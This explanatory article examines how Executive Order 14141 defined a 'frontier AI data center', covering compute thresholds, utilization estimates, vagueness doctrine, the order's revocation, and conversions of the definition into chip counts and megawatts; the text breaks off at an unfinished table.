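# How US Federal Policy Defines a "Frontier AI Data Center" and Writes Compute Thresholds into Law

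## Data centers, training compute and why laws need a cutoff

"Frontier AI data center" is a term from US federal policy for a computing facility powerful enough to produce an AI model about as advanced as the best of its time. President Joe Biden introduced it in January 2025 in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Biden told two departments to look for federal land that companies could lease for such facilities. President Donald Trump revoked the order six months later. Lawmakers and officials have also set similar cutoffs using other measures, such as the electricity a site needs or the number of calculations used to train a model. A cutoff based on the number of calculations is called a compute threshold, where "compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power. All these definitions depend on a few engineering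 quantities that are easy to confuse.

### What an AI data center contains

The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 defines a data center as a facility that mainly contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. The United States has over 5,000 data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026). Many handle email, websites and video, and run mostly on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips suited to routine tasks done in sequence. An AI data center may need tens of thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). An advanced GPU can draw 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical data-center CPU.

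The chips sit in cabinets called racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia, which holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove the heat from an Nvidia rack like this, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. Fast network links join the racks into a computing cluster so thousands of chips can work on one task. Backup generators provide power if the main supply fails.

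The AI chips use less than half of a data center's electricity. For a site full of recent Nvidia hardware running at its peak, Epoch AI estimates that the other parts inside the servers multiply the GPUs' power draw by 1.53, the remaining computing equipment by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses by another 1.4. The whole site therefore draws about 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which account for about 41% of the total.

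### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters. The longest stage is usually pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge. Developers then refine the model in shorter stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. When the model is finished, people send it requests, and computing each answer is called inference.

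Frontier training concentrates a great deal of computing in one place. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Inference is easier to spread over smaller sites. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, points out that one request takes very little compute, but a popular model answers so many that their total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

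One building can do both jobs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that operators may run many workloads side by side or divide a site among customers. A facility's size therefore limits what someone could train there, but it is poor evidence of what anyone is training.

### Operations, speed and electrical power

An operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step by a computer. Laws usually refer to "integer or floating-point operations", which covers both whole numbers and numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Operations per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or cluster can perform them, whether or not it is in use. The law journal article compares the total to the distance a car has traveled; in that analogy, FLOP/s is how fast the car can go.

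In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) work through the simplest case, a single chip. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, or 604,800 seconds, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (10^20 is a one followed by twenty zeros). A chip half as fast reaches the same total in two weeks. Unlike a limit on speed, a limit on total operations would treat the two runs alike.

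The third quantity is electrical power, measured in megawatts. The Congressional Research Service notes that megawatts have become the main way to state a site's size because a site cannot run more chips than it can power. But the computing speed a megawatt supports depends on the chips. According to Epoch AI's data, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment with the combined speed of about 818,000 H100 chips. Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, has 824 megawatts with the speed of 1,019,000 H100s. Abilene is about 25% faster with a fifth less power, so which site ranks as larger depends on the unit.

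Megawatt figures also need a label, because the size of a "100-megawatt" site depends on whether the number refers to the computing equipment or the whole facility, and to capacity or average consumption. Cooling and other overheads put a whole facility's power 20–50% above that of its computing equipment, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

A short formula connects the hardware to the total:

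**training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of the hardware's peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the normal range for language models. The peak speed figure has to match the number format used in the run, since a chip typically runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

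*Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report on a model of that name, contains a small worked case. One training stage occupied 128 chips for 1,021,968 seconds, a little under twelve days. Each chip had a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, and the developer put utilization at 85%:

128 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.85 × 1,021,968 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations

That 85% is far outside the usual range. At 40%, the same twelve days would come to about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, less than half as many. *EngGPT2* (2026), from another developer, reports an average of about 21% for pre-training. The discrepancy may arise partly because engineers use "utilization" for two different measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a test in which eight GPUs training a large model averaged 93%. Figures that high usually measure how much of the time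 a chip is busy, and a busy chip can still fall far short of its peak arithmetic speed. Utilization is therefore much more open to dispute than chip counts or datasheet figures.

A second method needs no hardware data. For each piece of text (a "token") processed in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to calculate corrections to the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters that are active at each step. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods normally agree to within a factor of two, so a regulator can check one against the other. They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple to apply, works with any training technique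 and lets developers keep their training methods private.

A compute total also depends on which work is counted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and that developers repeat it too often to re-measure each time. The Erben study, which Heim co-wrote a year later, recommends counting all computation that directly shapes the deployed model's parameters. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of one model's compute in the stages after pre-training.

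### Why a law needs a coverage test

Any law that imposes a duty or offers a benefit needs a coverage test, which determines who the law applies to. Lawmakers often care about things that are hard to measure, especially in advance. For example, nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it is trained. Lawmakers therefore choose a proxy, something easier to measure that tends to go with the real concern. Training compute is an attractive proxy because developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it to some extent, and models trained with more of it are generally more capable. Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds but consider training compute a crude proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would mostly rely on tests of the model itself to choose safeguards.

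If a test covers too much, developers of harmless models must pay for reports and evaluations, and the regulator's staff must read them. This can affect many models. Only two had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts over 200 by the time of its writing. A test that covers too little misses the cases that prompted the law. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, lawmakers need a better proxy or a second criterion.

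Coverage has often benefited data centers, though much of the writing on thresholds assumes it is a burden. Biden's order offered access to federal land, and Trump's replacement offers financial support and faster permits, so companies have reason to want to qualify. If the definition is too broad, public land and money go to projects that did not need the help. Bills in Congress that would restrict data centers or make them disclose more set thresholds from 20 to 100 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service takes that range as a sign of how hard it may be to tell AI data centers from ordinary ones.

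### Fixed thresholds and relative definitions

A fixed numerical threshold is useful because a company can calculate for itself whether it is over the limit. Trump's replacement order, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), for example, applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. *EngGPT2* reports a total of 5.7 × 10^22 operations across all training stages, about 175 times below the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

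But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If a law set its threshold at the size of the largest training run on the day it passed, and growth continued at that rate, the largest run after t years would be between 4^t and 5^t times the threshold, or 16 to 25 times after two years. The threshold would then cover many models well below the frontier. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 operations, a figure common in US texts, to February 2025. It projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

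A relative definition compares a thing with the best of its time, so it keeps up with technology without anyone amending it. Biden's order used one when it referred to "the state of the art". Erben and colleagues give the example of a numerical version, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest known training run. However, a firm planning a new model cannot be sure where such a threshold will be when the model is finished. Applying it also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret, and a leading laboratory could shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

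Whether a threshold should be fixed or move with the frontier depends on what lawmakers fear. If they fear abilities nobody has seen before, a moving threshold can track the newest models, and older ones can safely drop out of coverage. If they fear a particular ability, such as help with building a weapon, a year-old model that has it is still just as dangerous. Better algorithms will also let developers reach that ability with less compute, so even a fixed threshold may come to miss models it was meant to catch, which is a reason to lower thresholds over time. Erben and colleagues give two opposing reasons to raise them: regulators have limited staff, and society may learn to cope with abilities that once looked alarming. They prefer a threshold that a standing expert body continuously reviews.

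### Orders, rules, bills and statutes

How hard a threshold is to change depends on the kind of legal text that contains it. A statute is a law that Congress has passed and the president has signed, or that Congress has passed again over a veto. Courts enforce it against everyone it covers. Changing a statute normally takes another statute, so a threshold in one can remain unchanged for a long time unless Congress lets an agency adjust it. A bill is a proposed statute. It has no legal force, and it expires if Congress does not pass it before the two-year congressional term ends.

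A department or commission issues an agency rule using power that a statute has given it. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version, which binds companies much as a statute does. Courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond the agency's powers. The agency can amend its rule, generally by repeating these steps.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies within the limits of existing law, and a president can cancel it with a signature. Under the typical closing terms of Executive Order 14318, agencies must carry it out consistently with other law and only as far as Congress has provided money. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company whose project passes the 100-megawatt test cannot sue for a permit based on the order alone.

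A president generally has to regulate private companies through an agency with statutory power over them, which takes time. In October 2023, Biden's earlier Executive Order 14110 called for reports on very large models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out in September 2024. The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the order.

The 2025 definition of a frontier AI data center is also no longer in force, because a single sentence in Executive Order 14318 revoked Executive Order 14141, which contained it, on July 23, 2025. As of early December 2026, the main federal proposals on frontier AI are still bills or draft bills, so none of their thresholds is legally binding.

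## How Executive Order 14141 defined a frontier AI data center

Section 3(m) of Executive Order 14141 defines a frontier AI data center as an AI data center that could be used to develop, within a reasonable time, an AI model that approximately matches or surpasses the state of the art at the time of the model's development. The comparison can be based on the model's performance or on the computing resources used to develop it. The definition contains no number, and the order does not define "reasonable", "approximately" or "state of the art". Two other definitions in section 3 also limit which buildings can qualify.

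### Which buildings count

The order's text in the Federal Register describes a data center in much the same terms as the 2007 energy law. The facility must operate persistently in a fixed location, and it can occupy several structures or a dedicated space inside one, so a campus or a rented hall in a shared building can count. The words "fixed location" make it hard to treat distant campuses as one data center, even if a developer links them by fiber and trains a single model across them. Campuses that could train a leading model only by working together would then not qualify as frontier AI data centers.

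An "AI data center" is a data center "used primarily with respect to developing or operating AI". Operating AI includes inference, so a site that does no training can meet this part of the definition. "Primarily" is harder to apply because it could refer to floor space, chips, electricity or computing time. A percentage threshold would not solve this. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, a July 2026 bill on data center taxes and disclosure, requires only that at least 20% of a facility be used for AI and that it contain at least one GPU. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the bill doesn't specify how to calculate the 20%, so developers may not know whether they are covered.

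The word "primarily" can also exclude very capable sites. A 1,000-megawatt cloud campus that devotes 40% of its power to AI has twice the AI capacity of a 200-megawatt site used only for AI, but only the smaller site is clearly an AI data center under Biden's order. Under Warner's bill, both would probably qualify.

### Capability rather than use

The building must be "capable of being used to develop" a leading model, but nobody has to be developing one there. A company could use a site entirely for inference, or rent it out to hundreds of customers, and the site would still qualify if its chips and network could support a frontier training run. The owner's skill is also irrelevant, so a property company with no AI researchers could own a frontier AI data center.

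The order had a separate term for actual use, "frontier AI training", which Section 3(o) defined as developing a model that meets the same standard relative to the state of the art. The order used this term where the activity mattered. For example, companies applying for a site had to describe the frontier AI training they proposed to do there, but none of the lease terms listed in the order required them to do it.

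The focus on capability suits a program for facilities that did not exist yet. Read literally, the definitions of "data center" and "AI data center" depend on present use, so they exclude an empty building. But the order repeatedly refers to constructing frontier AI data centers, and officials could have judged the plans only by what the finished sites could do.

Section 3(m) is less clear about which equipment to assume. It could refer to the installed chips or to the best chips the building could power and cool. An operator may replace the chips several times during a building's life, and a site with old chips might become capable of frontier training after an upgrade. For a site that has not been built, the planned chips are the only ones to judge.

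"Develop" is also broader than "train". Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models used about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If developing a model includes the experiments that lead up to the final run, a site needs far more capacity than that run uses, and far fewer sites qualify than if only the final run counts. The phrase "computational resources used in its development" doesn't settle which meaning applies, because it repeats the same word.

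Without the phrase "within a reasonable time frame," the definition would cover almost any computing cluster. Even a small cluster would eventually perform as many operations as a frontier model requires, so the time limit in effect sets a minimum speed. The order does not specify the limit, so any estimate of it in months, or of the chips and megawatts needed to meet it, depends on one's assumptions. The state of the art also advances while a model trains, which puts slow sites at a disadvantage.

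### Matching the state of the art

A site qualifies if it can support a model at the frontier of either performance or computing resources. A facility able to supply a record amount of training compute would count even if the resulting model were disappointing. A much smaller facility would count if an efficient method let someone train a top-scoring model there. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, shows the effect of this choice with two versions of a California bill. The first covered models that passed either a compute test or a performance test, so the performance test widened the bill. The later version required models to pass both a compute test and a cost test, which narrowed it.

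Model performance is an awkward test for a data center because a model's scores depend on the developer's algorithms, training data and staff as well as on the chips. An official who assumed that a tenant would use a leading laboratory's best methods would find more sites "capable" than one who assumed published methods. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because if "developing" a model includes adjusting a strong existing one, a modest cluster could qualify by producing a model close to the frontier, even though someone else had done nearly all the computing elsewhere.

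Section 3(m) also does not require a general-purpose model. The order defines an "AI model" as a component of an information system that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs. The best weather model or chess program fits that description, and a small data center may be enough to train it. By contrast, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, covered models trained on broad data, usable in many contexts and containing at least tens of billions of parameters. The drafters of the 2025 order evidently had large general models in mind. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, published with the order, described the planned sites as "gigawatt-scale", a size the definition does not mention.

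"Approximately match or surpass" covers models slightly behind the leader. Some allowance is sensible because officials would often have only estimates of the leader's training compute. But the order does not specify a margin, and the right one would differ between the two measures. A model trained with half the leader's compute may still be close behind it, whereas scoring half as high on a test may be a very poor result.

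The definition compares a future model with the state of the art at the time that model is developed. Officials choosing sites in 2025 for data centers due to open at the end of 2027 would therefore have had to predict the state of the art in 2028 or later. A data center can also lose its frontier status when better models appear that could not be matched using its equipment, though an upgrade could restore that status. The definition does not specify whether the state of the art includes models that laboratories have built but not released.

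The 2025 order didn't assign anyone to answer these questions. In Executive Order 14110, Biden had told the Commerce Department to define and update the technical conditions for covered models and computing clusters, and had set numerical thresholds to apply until it did. The 2025 order contains no similar instruction. The closest is its instruction to the AI Safety Institute, a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up to test advanced models, to study the security implications of publicly available models that the institute's director deemed "globally significant". In practice, the secretaries of defense and energy would have decided what counted as a frontier AI data center when they judged applications. They had to consult each other on the winners but did not have to publish how they interpreted "state of the art".

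### Possible origins of the wording

The order cites no policy paper for section 3(m). The most similar earlier government text is Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, which the order cites for other purposes. The memorandum described a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. The 2025 definition also compared models with the best of their time, but by either performance or computing resources, and it used that comparison to define a data center. It dropped "general-purpose" and the reference to benchmarks, which would have resolved some of the questions above.

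Lawyers had also discussed relative definitions before January 2025. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023), a short guide to US federal law, pointed to generic medicines as a precedent with parallels to a definition of frontier AI that compares one model with others. The Food and Drug Administration approves a generic by comparing it with a specific drug it has already approved, whereas section 3(m) names no product for comparison. No public evidence connects the guide, or the Institute for Law & AI's later paper, to the drafting of the order.

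### What the label led to

Section 4 of the order used the definition to decide what companies could build on federal land. Biden gave the Defense and Energy Departments less than three years to go from a list of sites to working facilities:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Each department identifies at least three suitable sites, if possible |
| March 31, 2025 | The departments open competitions for leases, which close within 30 days |
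| June 30, 2025 | The departments announce the winners |
| End of 2025 | Agencies aim to finish the permits needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Winners aim to begin construction |
| December 31, 2027 | Sites aim to operate at full capacity |

Applicants had to submit plans for financing, construction, labor standards, security and AI training. The secretaries would weigh these along with the applicant's staff, experience and effect on competition. They were to choose at least one joint bid from small or medium-sized organizations if they received a suitable one. Atlantic Council fellow Will LaRivee, writing in early 2025, welcomed this as a check on the largest companies but thought such a project could be daunting for newcomers. Many of these instructions applied only to the extent that existing law allowed them and the secretaries considered them in the public interest.

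The winners would pay all costs, including the market value of the land and any new transmission lines. They also had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour, so they could not buy surplus solar power at noon to offset what the servers used at night. Solar, wind, nuclear and geothermal power qualified, as did fossil-fuel plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

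Other lease terms concerned the AI work itself. Tenants had to follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including the protection of model weights (a model's parameters). Anyone who owned or operated a frontier AI data center on one of these sites had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations. The agreement would cover models that companies developed, ran or stored there, so it could include models far from the frontier. Tenants also had to plan how to offer startups and small firms any computing capacity not dedicated to frontier training or otherwise allocated.

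The shifting definition could have created a loophole in these terms. The duties on clean power, model evaluation and spare computing refer to a "frontier AI data center", while some duties on investors and national security refer more broadly to AI infrastructure or AI data centers on federal sites. On a literal reading, a tenant whose equipment fell behind the state of the art might have escaped the first set of duties but not the second. The departments could have easily prevented this by naming the building in each lease and fixing the duties for the whole lease.

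### Choosing applicants and punishing operators

A definition this loose can work when officials use it to choose among applicants. They can prefer a large, well-financed cluster to a small one without knowing exactly where the frontier begins. A company that misjudges the standard loses a competition, and the order gave nobody a right to sue under it.

The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1998, in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley*. Congress had told the federal arts agency to consider "decency and respect" when awarding grants, and artists challenged the wording as too vague. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, conceded that the terms were opaque and could raise serious problems in a criminal statute or a regulatory scheme. But when the government acts "as patron rather than sovereign", she wrote, "the consequences of imprecision are not constitutionally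 severe." Ruling otherwise, she reasoned, would cast doubt on every public scholarship awarded for "excellence". A lease of federal land is similar to an arts grant in that the government is offering something of its own and nobody has to apply.

The constitutional guarantee of due process requires a law that punishes people to give them fair notice of what it forbids. A court can strike down such a law if it is so unclear that people have to guess at its meaning, or if it gives officials too much freedom to decide whom to pursue.

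If Congress used the wording of section 3(m) in a law that fined anyone running an unregistered frontier AI data center, an operator would need to know how much computing its rivals were using for unannounced models to tell whether the law applied. It would also have to guess how a regulator would interpret "reasonable" and "approximately". Even if the operator changed nothing, a newly published training method could bring its data center under the law, and a rival's enormous training run could take it out again. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how such uncertainty is likely to lead some companies to comply when they need not and others to break the law without realizing it.

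*Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926) suggests how a court might respond. The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished contractors on public works for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because employers paid a range of wages and the boundaries of the locality were uncertain. The wage standard was relative, much like a comparison with the state of the art. Contractors could at least ask what other builders were paying, while a data center operator usually cannot find out what a competing laboratory is training.

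But *Connally* does not rule out every relative definition. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that courts are more lenient with business regulation because companies can study the rules in advance and may be able to ask the regulator what they mean. The Court also tolerates more imprecision when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. A relative definition would be much more likely to survive a challenge if an agency regularly published the figure or model to compare with and punished nobody for failing to meet a standard it had not yet announced.

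The main obstacle is then how long agencies take to write rules. Van Arsdale and Frazier report that a federal rule takes an average of 1.5 years to write at the Transportation Department and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, training compute would rise about eight- to elevenfold in 1.5 years. An agency could not solve this by tying its rules to an outside list of leading models that changes over time, because federal regulations must specify a fixed version of any standard they adopt. Congress, however, can use a changing standard, as it did when it defined "drug" using a reference book that experts revise. It can also authorize an agency to update a rule on a faster schedule. Existing law has allowed fast updates too. For decades, one agency issued weekly limits on the volume of certain farm goods because it could not predict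 markets and weather a month ahead.

Section 4(i) of Biden's order combined leasing with punishment by telling the secretary of defense to issue security regulations, with penalties, for computing hardware on Defense Department sites that housed frontier AI infrastructure. Fair notice would have been much less of a problem there than in a law covering every data center in the country. The companies would have applied for a frontier site and signed a lease, so they would have known that the rules were meant for them. The argument about vague wording is therefore right in most cases, but it depends on whether a company has been told, before it acts, that it is covered, as well as on whether there is a penalty.

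### Revocation and the federal site programs

LaRivee had urged Trump to keep the order, perhaps with less emphasis on AI safety and clean energy. Trump instead revoked all of it in section 4 of Executive Order 14318. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an online copy of part of the US Code, includes the full text of the replacement order in its notes. The replacement order's 100-megawatt test does not refer to the state of the art.

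The new order kept the plan to use federal land. Section 9 directed the Interior and Energy Departments to offer access to suitable sites, and the secretary of defense to competitively lease land on military installations when the secretary thought it necessary or desirable. The order dropped Biden's lease terms on hourly clean power, agreements with the AI Safety Institute, spare computing for small firms and bids from groups of smaller organizations. Departments could still negotiate similar terms in individual leases.

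The Energy Department's program continued after a new order replaced Biden's. In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the department listed 16 possible sites and asked companies for information on developing them. On July 24, one day after the revocation, it announced that it had selected four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

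In March 2026, the Defense Department selected two private developers under its program, the Carlyle Group and CyrusOne, to build large data centers on federal land in Texas and Utah. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) reports that the Texas project could require more power than all of El Paso and that the department had not explained where the power for the two projects would come from. Biden's terms would have required the developers to match their electricity use with new clean generation. The developers are also starting well after January 1, 2026, Biden's target date for construction.

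Congress has since debated restrictions on these leases without using the frontier label. A provision in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill would bar the department from leasing land for data centers unless the companies agreed not to use equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026). The Army called this unworkable and said it would drive away more than $1.3 billion of private investment. An amendment that the House Armed Services Committee (2026) published in June would have required the secretary of defense to certify the military purpose of a commercial data center 90 days before signing a lease. Its text refers simply to a "data center". Neither proposal depends much on whether a site could train a leading model.

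### Later use of the term

Federal policy seems to have rarely used the term "frontier AI data center" after July 2025. Section 1531 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to consider the energy and usage needs of data centers on military installations. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's summary of the act, does not contain the term. Warner's bill defines an "AI data center" without a frontier category.

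The government remained interested in testing advanced models, but no longer tied that testing to land and buildings. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up voluntary arrangements for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for cybersecurity tests before release. Biden's lease terms would have covered a model based on where a company trained, ran or stored it, but whether a developer can take part under the 2026 order does not depend on where its computers are.

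The term is also absent from Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, whose full text is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents wherever the law permits, so an agency reviving the term today would probably have to write "frontier SI data center". For now the new name keeps the statutory definition of AI, although Trump also asked for a proposal to Congress for a new one. As Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains, the order does not alter earlier presidential actions, so section 3(m) remains in the historical record as Biden signed it.

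## Converting the definition into chips, months and megawatts

To turn the compute half of section 3(m) into a facility size, an official would divide the operations in a state-of-the-art training run by the number a single chip can perform in the time allowed. This gives the number of chips, which can be multiplied by the power each chip needs to get megawatts. The order contains none of these figures, so they have to come from outside estimates, some of which are rough.

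### The largest training runs

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Laboratories rarely publish such figures, so there may well have been larger runs since.

The best public guess about a newer model's training compute is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall computing supply that training took around 10^27 operations. That roughly matches the long-term trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, the frontier would reach about 3 × 10^27 operations in December 2026, eight months after the announcement, though this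 extrapolates from Greenblatt's guess.

OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included. An official ranking the two models by compute would therefore get a different order depending on whether "development" meant the final run or all the work behind it.

### A run of 5 × 10^26 operations

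Suppose a company wants to match Grok 4 using chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilization. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip performs

10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.46 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 5 × 10^26 operations by that figure gives about 145,000 chips. If the run can take a year, each chip performs 1.26 × 10^22 operations, and about 40,000 chips are enough. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site with 145,000 chips needs about 200 megawatts, and the site with 40,000 needs about 56 megawatts.

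This example uses the speed of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the H100 a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and says that most frontier training runs now appear to use 8-bit. At that speed the 100-day run needs only 73,000 chips and about 100 megawatts. The real reduction may be smaller, because faster arithmetic can leave chips idle for longer while data arrives. Nvidia's data sheet lists double that 8-bit speed, but its figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the arithmetic that frontier training generally does not use. Using that figure would therefore wrongly halve the chip count.

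Utilization matters as much as the number format. Erben and colleagues consider 20–60% normal, and over that range the chips needed in the original 100-day example fall from 289,000 to 96,000. Utilization changes slowly, however. Epoch AI found that it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, although only 22 models had usable estimates.

The power figure is also reasonably accurate. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's cluster data, lists 10,000 H100s at 15 megawatts and 8,000 at 11 megawatts, or 1.4 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia rates the chip alone at 700 watts. With the overheads for recent Nvidia hardware described earlier, that rises to about 1.2 kilowatts per chip for the computing equipment and 1.7 for the whole site. The 145,000 chips would then need about 180 megawatts for the computing equipment, or 250 for the whole site.

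Newer chips change both counts. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems performs about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, roughly as many as 2.5 H100s. One GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so a report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000.

Epoch AI compares sites with different hardware by converting each site's total 8-bit speed into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. Its estimates for Oracle's Abilene site, which uses GB200 systems, imply 0.81 kilowatts of power for computing equipment per H100 equivalent.

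The table repeats the calculation for larger runs, assuming 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization and hardware as efficient as Abilene's. The megawatt figures cover only computing equipment, and a whole site would need 20–50% more.

| Training run | 100 days | 8.6 months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 73,000 H100 equivalents, 59 MW | 28,000, 23 MW | 20,000, 16 MW |
| 10^27 (guess for Claude Mythos Preview) | 146,000, 118 MW | 56,000, 45 MW | 40,000, 32 MW |
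| 3 × 10^27 (trend for December 2026) | 439,000, 355 MW | 168,000, 136 MW | 120,000, 97 MW |

For the Grok 4 run alone, defensible readings of the same definition give figures from 16 megawatts to the 200 megawatts in the original example.

### How long is reasonable

One way to interpret "within a reasonable time frame" is as the longest training run that makes economic sense. Epoch AI calculates that this is about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later with better chips and methods.

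A simplified version of the argument, with the finishing date fixed, shows where the limit comes from. Epoch AI estimates that each year better algorithms make a given amount of compute about three times as effective, and hardware delivers about 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. The combined annual gain is about 4.05 times. A run lasting L years uses methods and chips that are L years old when it ends, so its value is proportional to L × 4.05^(−L). This is highest when L = 1/ln(4.05), or 0.715 years, which is the 8.6 months in the table. Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, so a one-year run is arguably reasonable, but a two-year run would be very hard to call reasonable.

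Officials would also have to decide when to make the comparison. Section 3(m) refers to the state of the art "at the time of the AI model's development", which could mean the start of training or the end. The 145,000-chip example used the frontier at the start. If the frontier is 5 × 10^26 when training begins and grows fivefold a year, it reaches 7.8 × 10^26 after 100 days and 2.5 × 10^27 after a year. Under the example's 16-bit assumptions, matching the frontier at the end of training would take 225,000 H100s for a 100-day run and 198,000 for a one-year run.

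Allowing a year instead of 100 days cuts the required cluster by almost three-quarters if officials measure the frontier when training starts, but by only 12% if they measure it when training ends. In the second case, the smallest cluster that can match the frontier has about 173,000 chips and takes seven and a half months. A smaller cluster would not catch up even with more time, because the compute needed to match the frontier grows faster than the cluster can supply it.

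### Three sites in January 2025 and now

When Biden signed the order on January 14, 2025, the largest released model for which Epoch AI has an estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations. A site with 7,300 H100 equivalents could have matched that in 100 days. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations and would have required 67,000 H100 equivalents over the same period. The required size was therefore nine times as large if a model that was finished or nearly finished but still secret counted as the state of the art.

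The table below uses the tougher comparison for January 2025, and both 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 for late 2026. The three sites' speeds come from Epoch AI's dated estimates, except Abilene's current speed, which is from late November 2026. The other two sites' current speeds are from May. All training times assume 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization and the whole site training one model.

| Site | H100 equivalents, January 2025 | Days to match Grok-3 | H100 equivalents, 2026 | Days for 10^27 | Days for 3 × 10^27 |
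|---|---|---|---|---|---|
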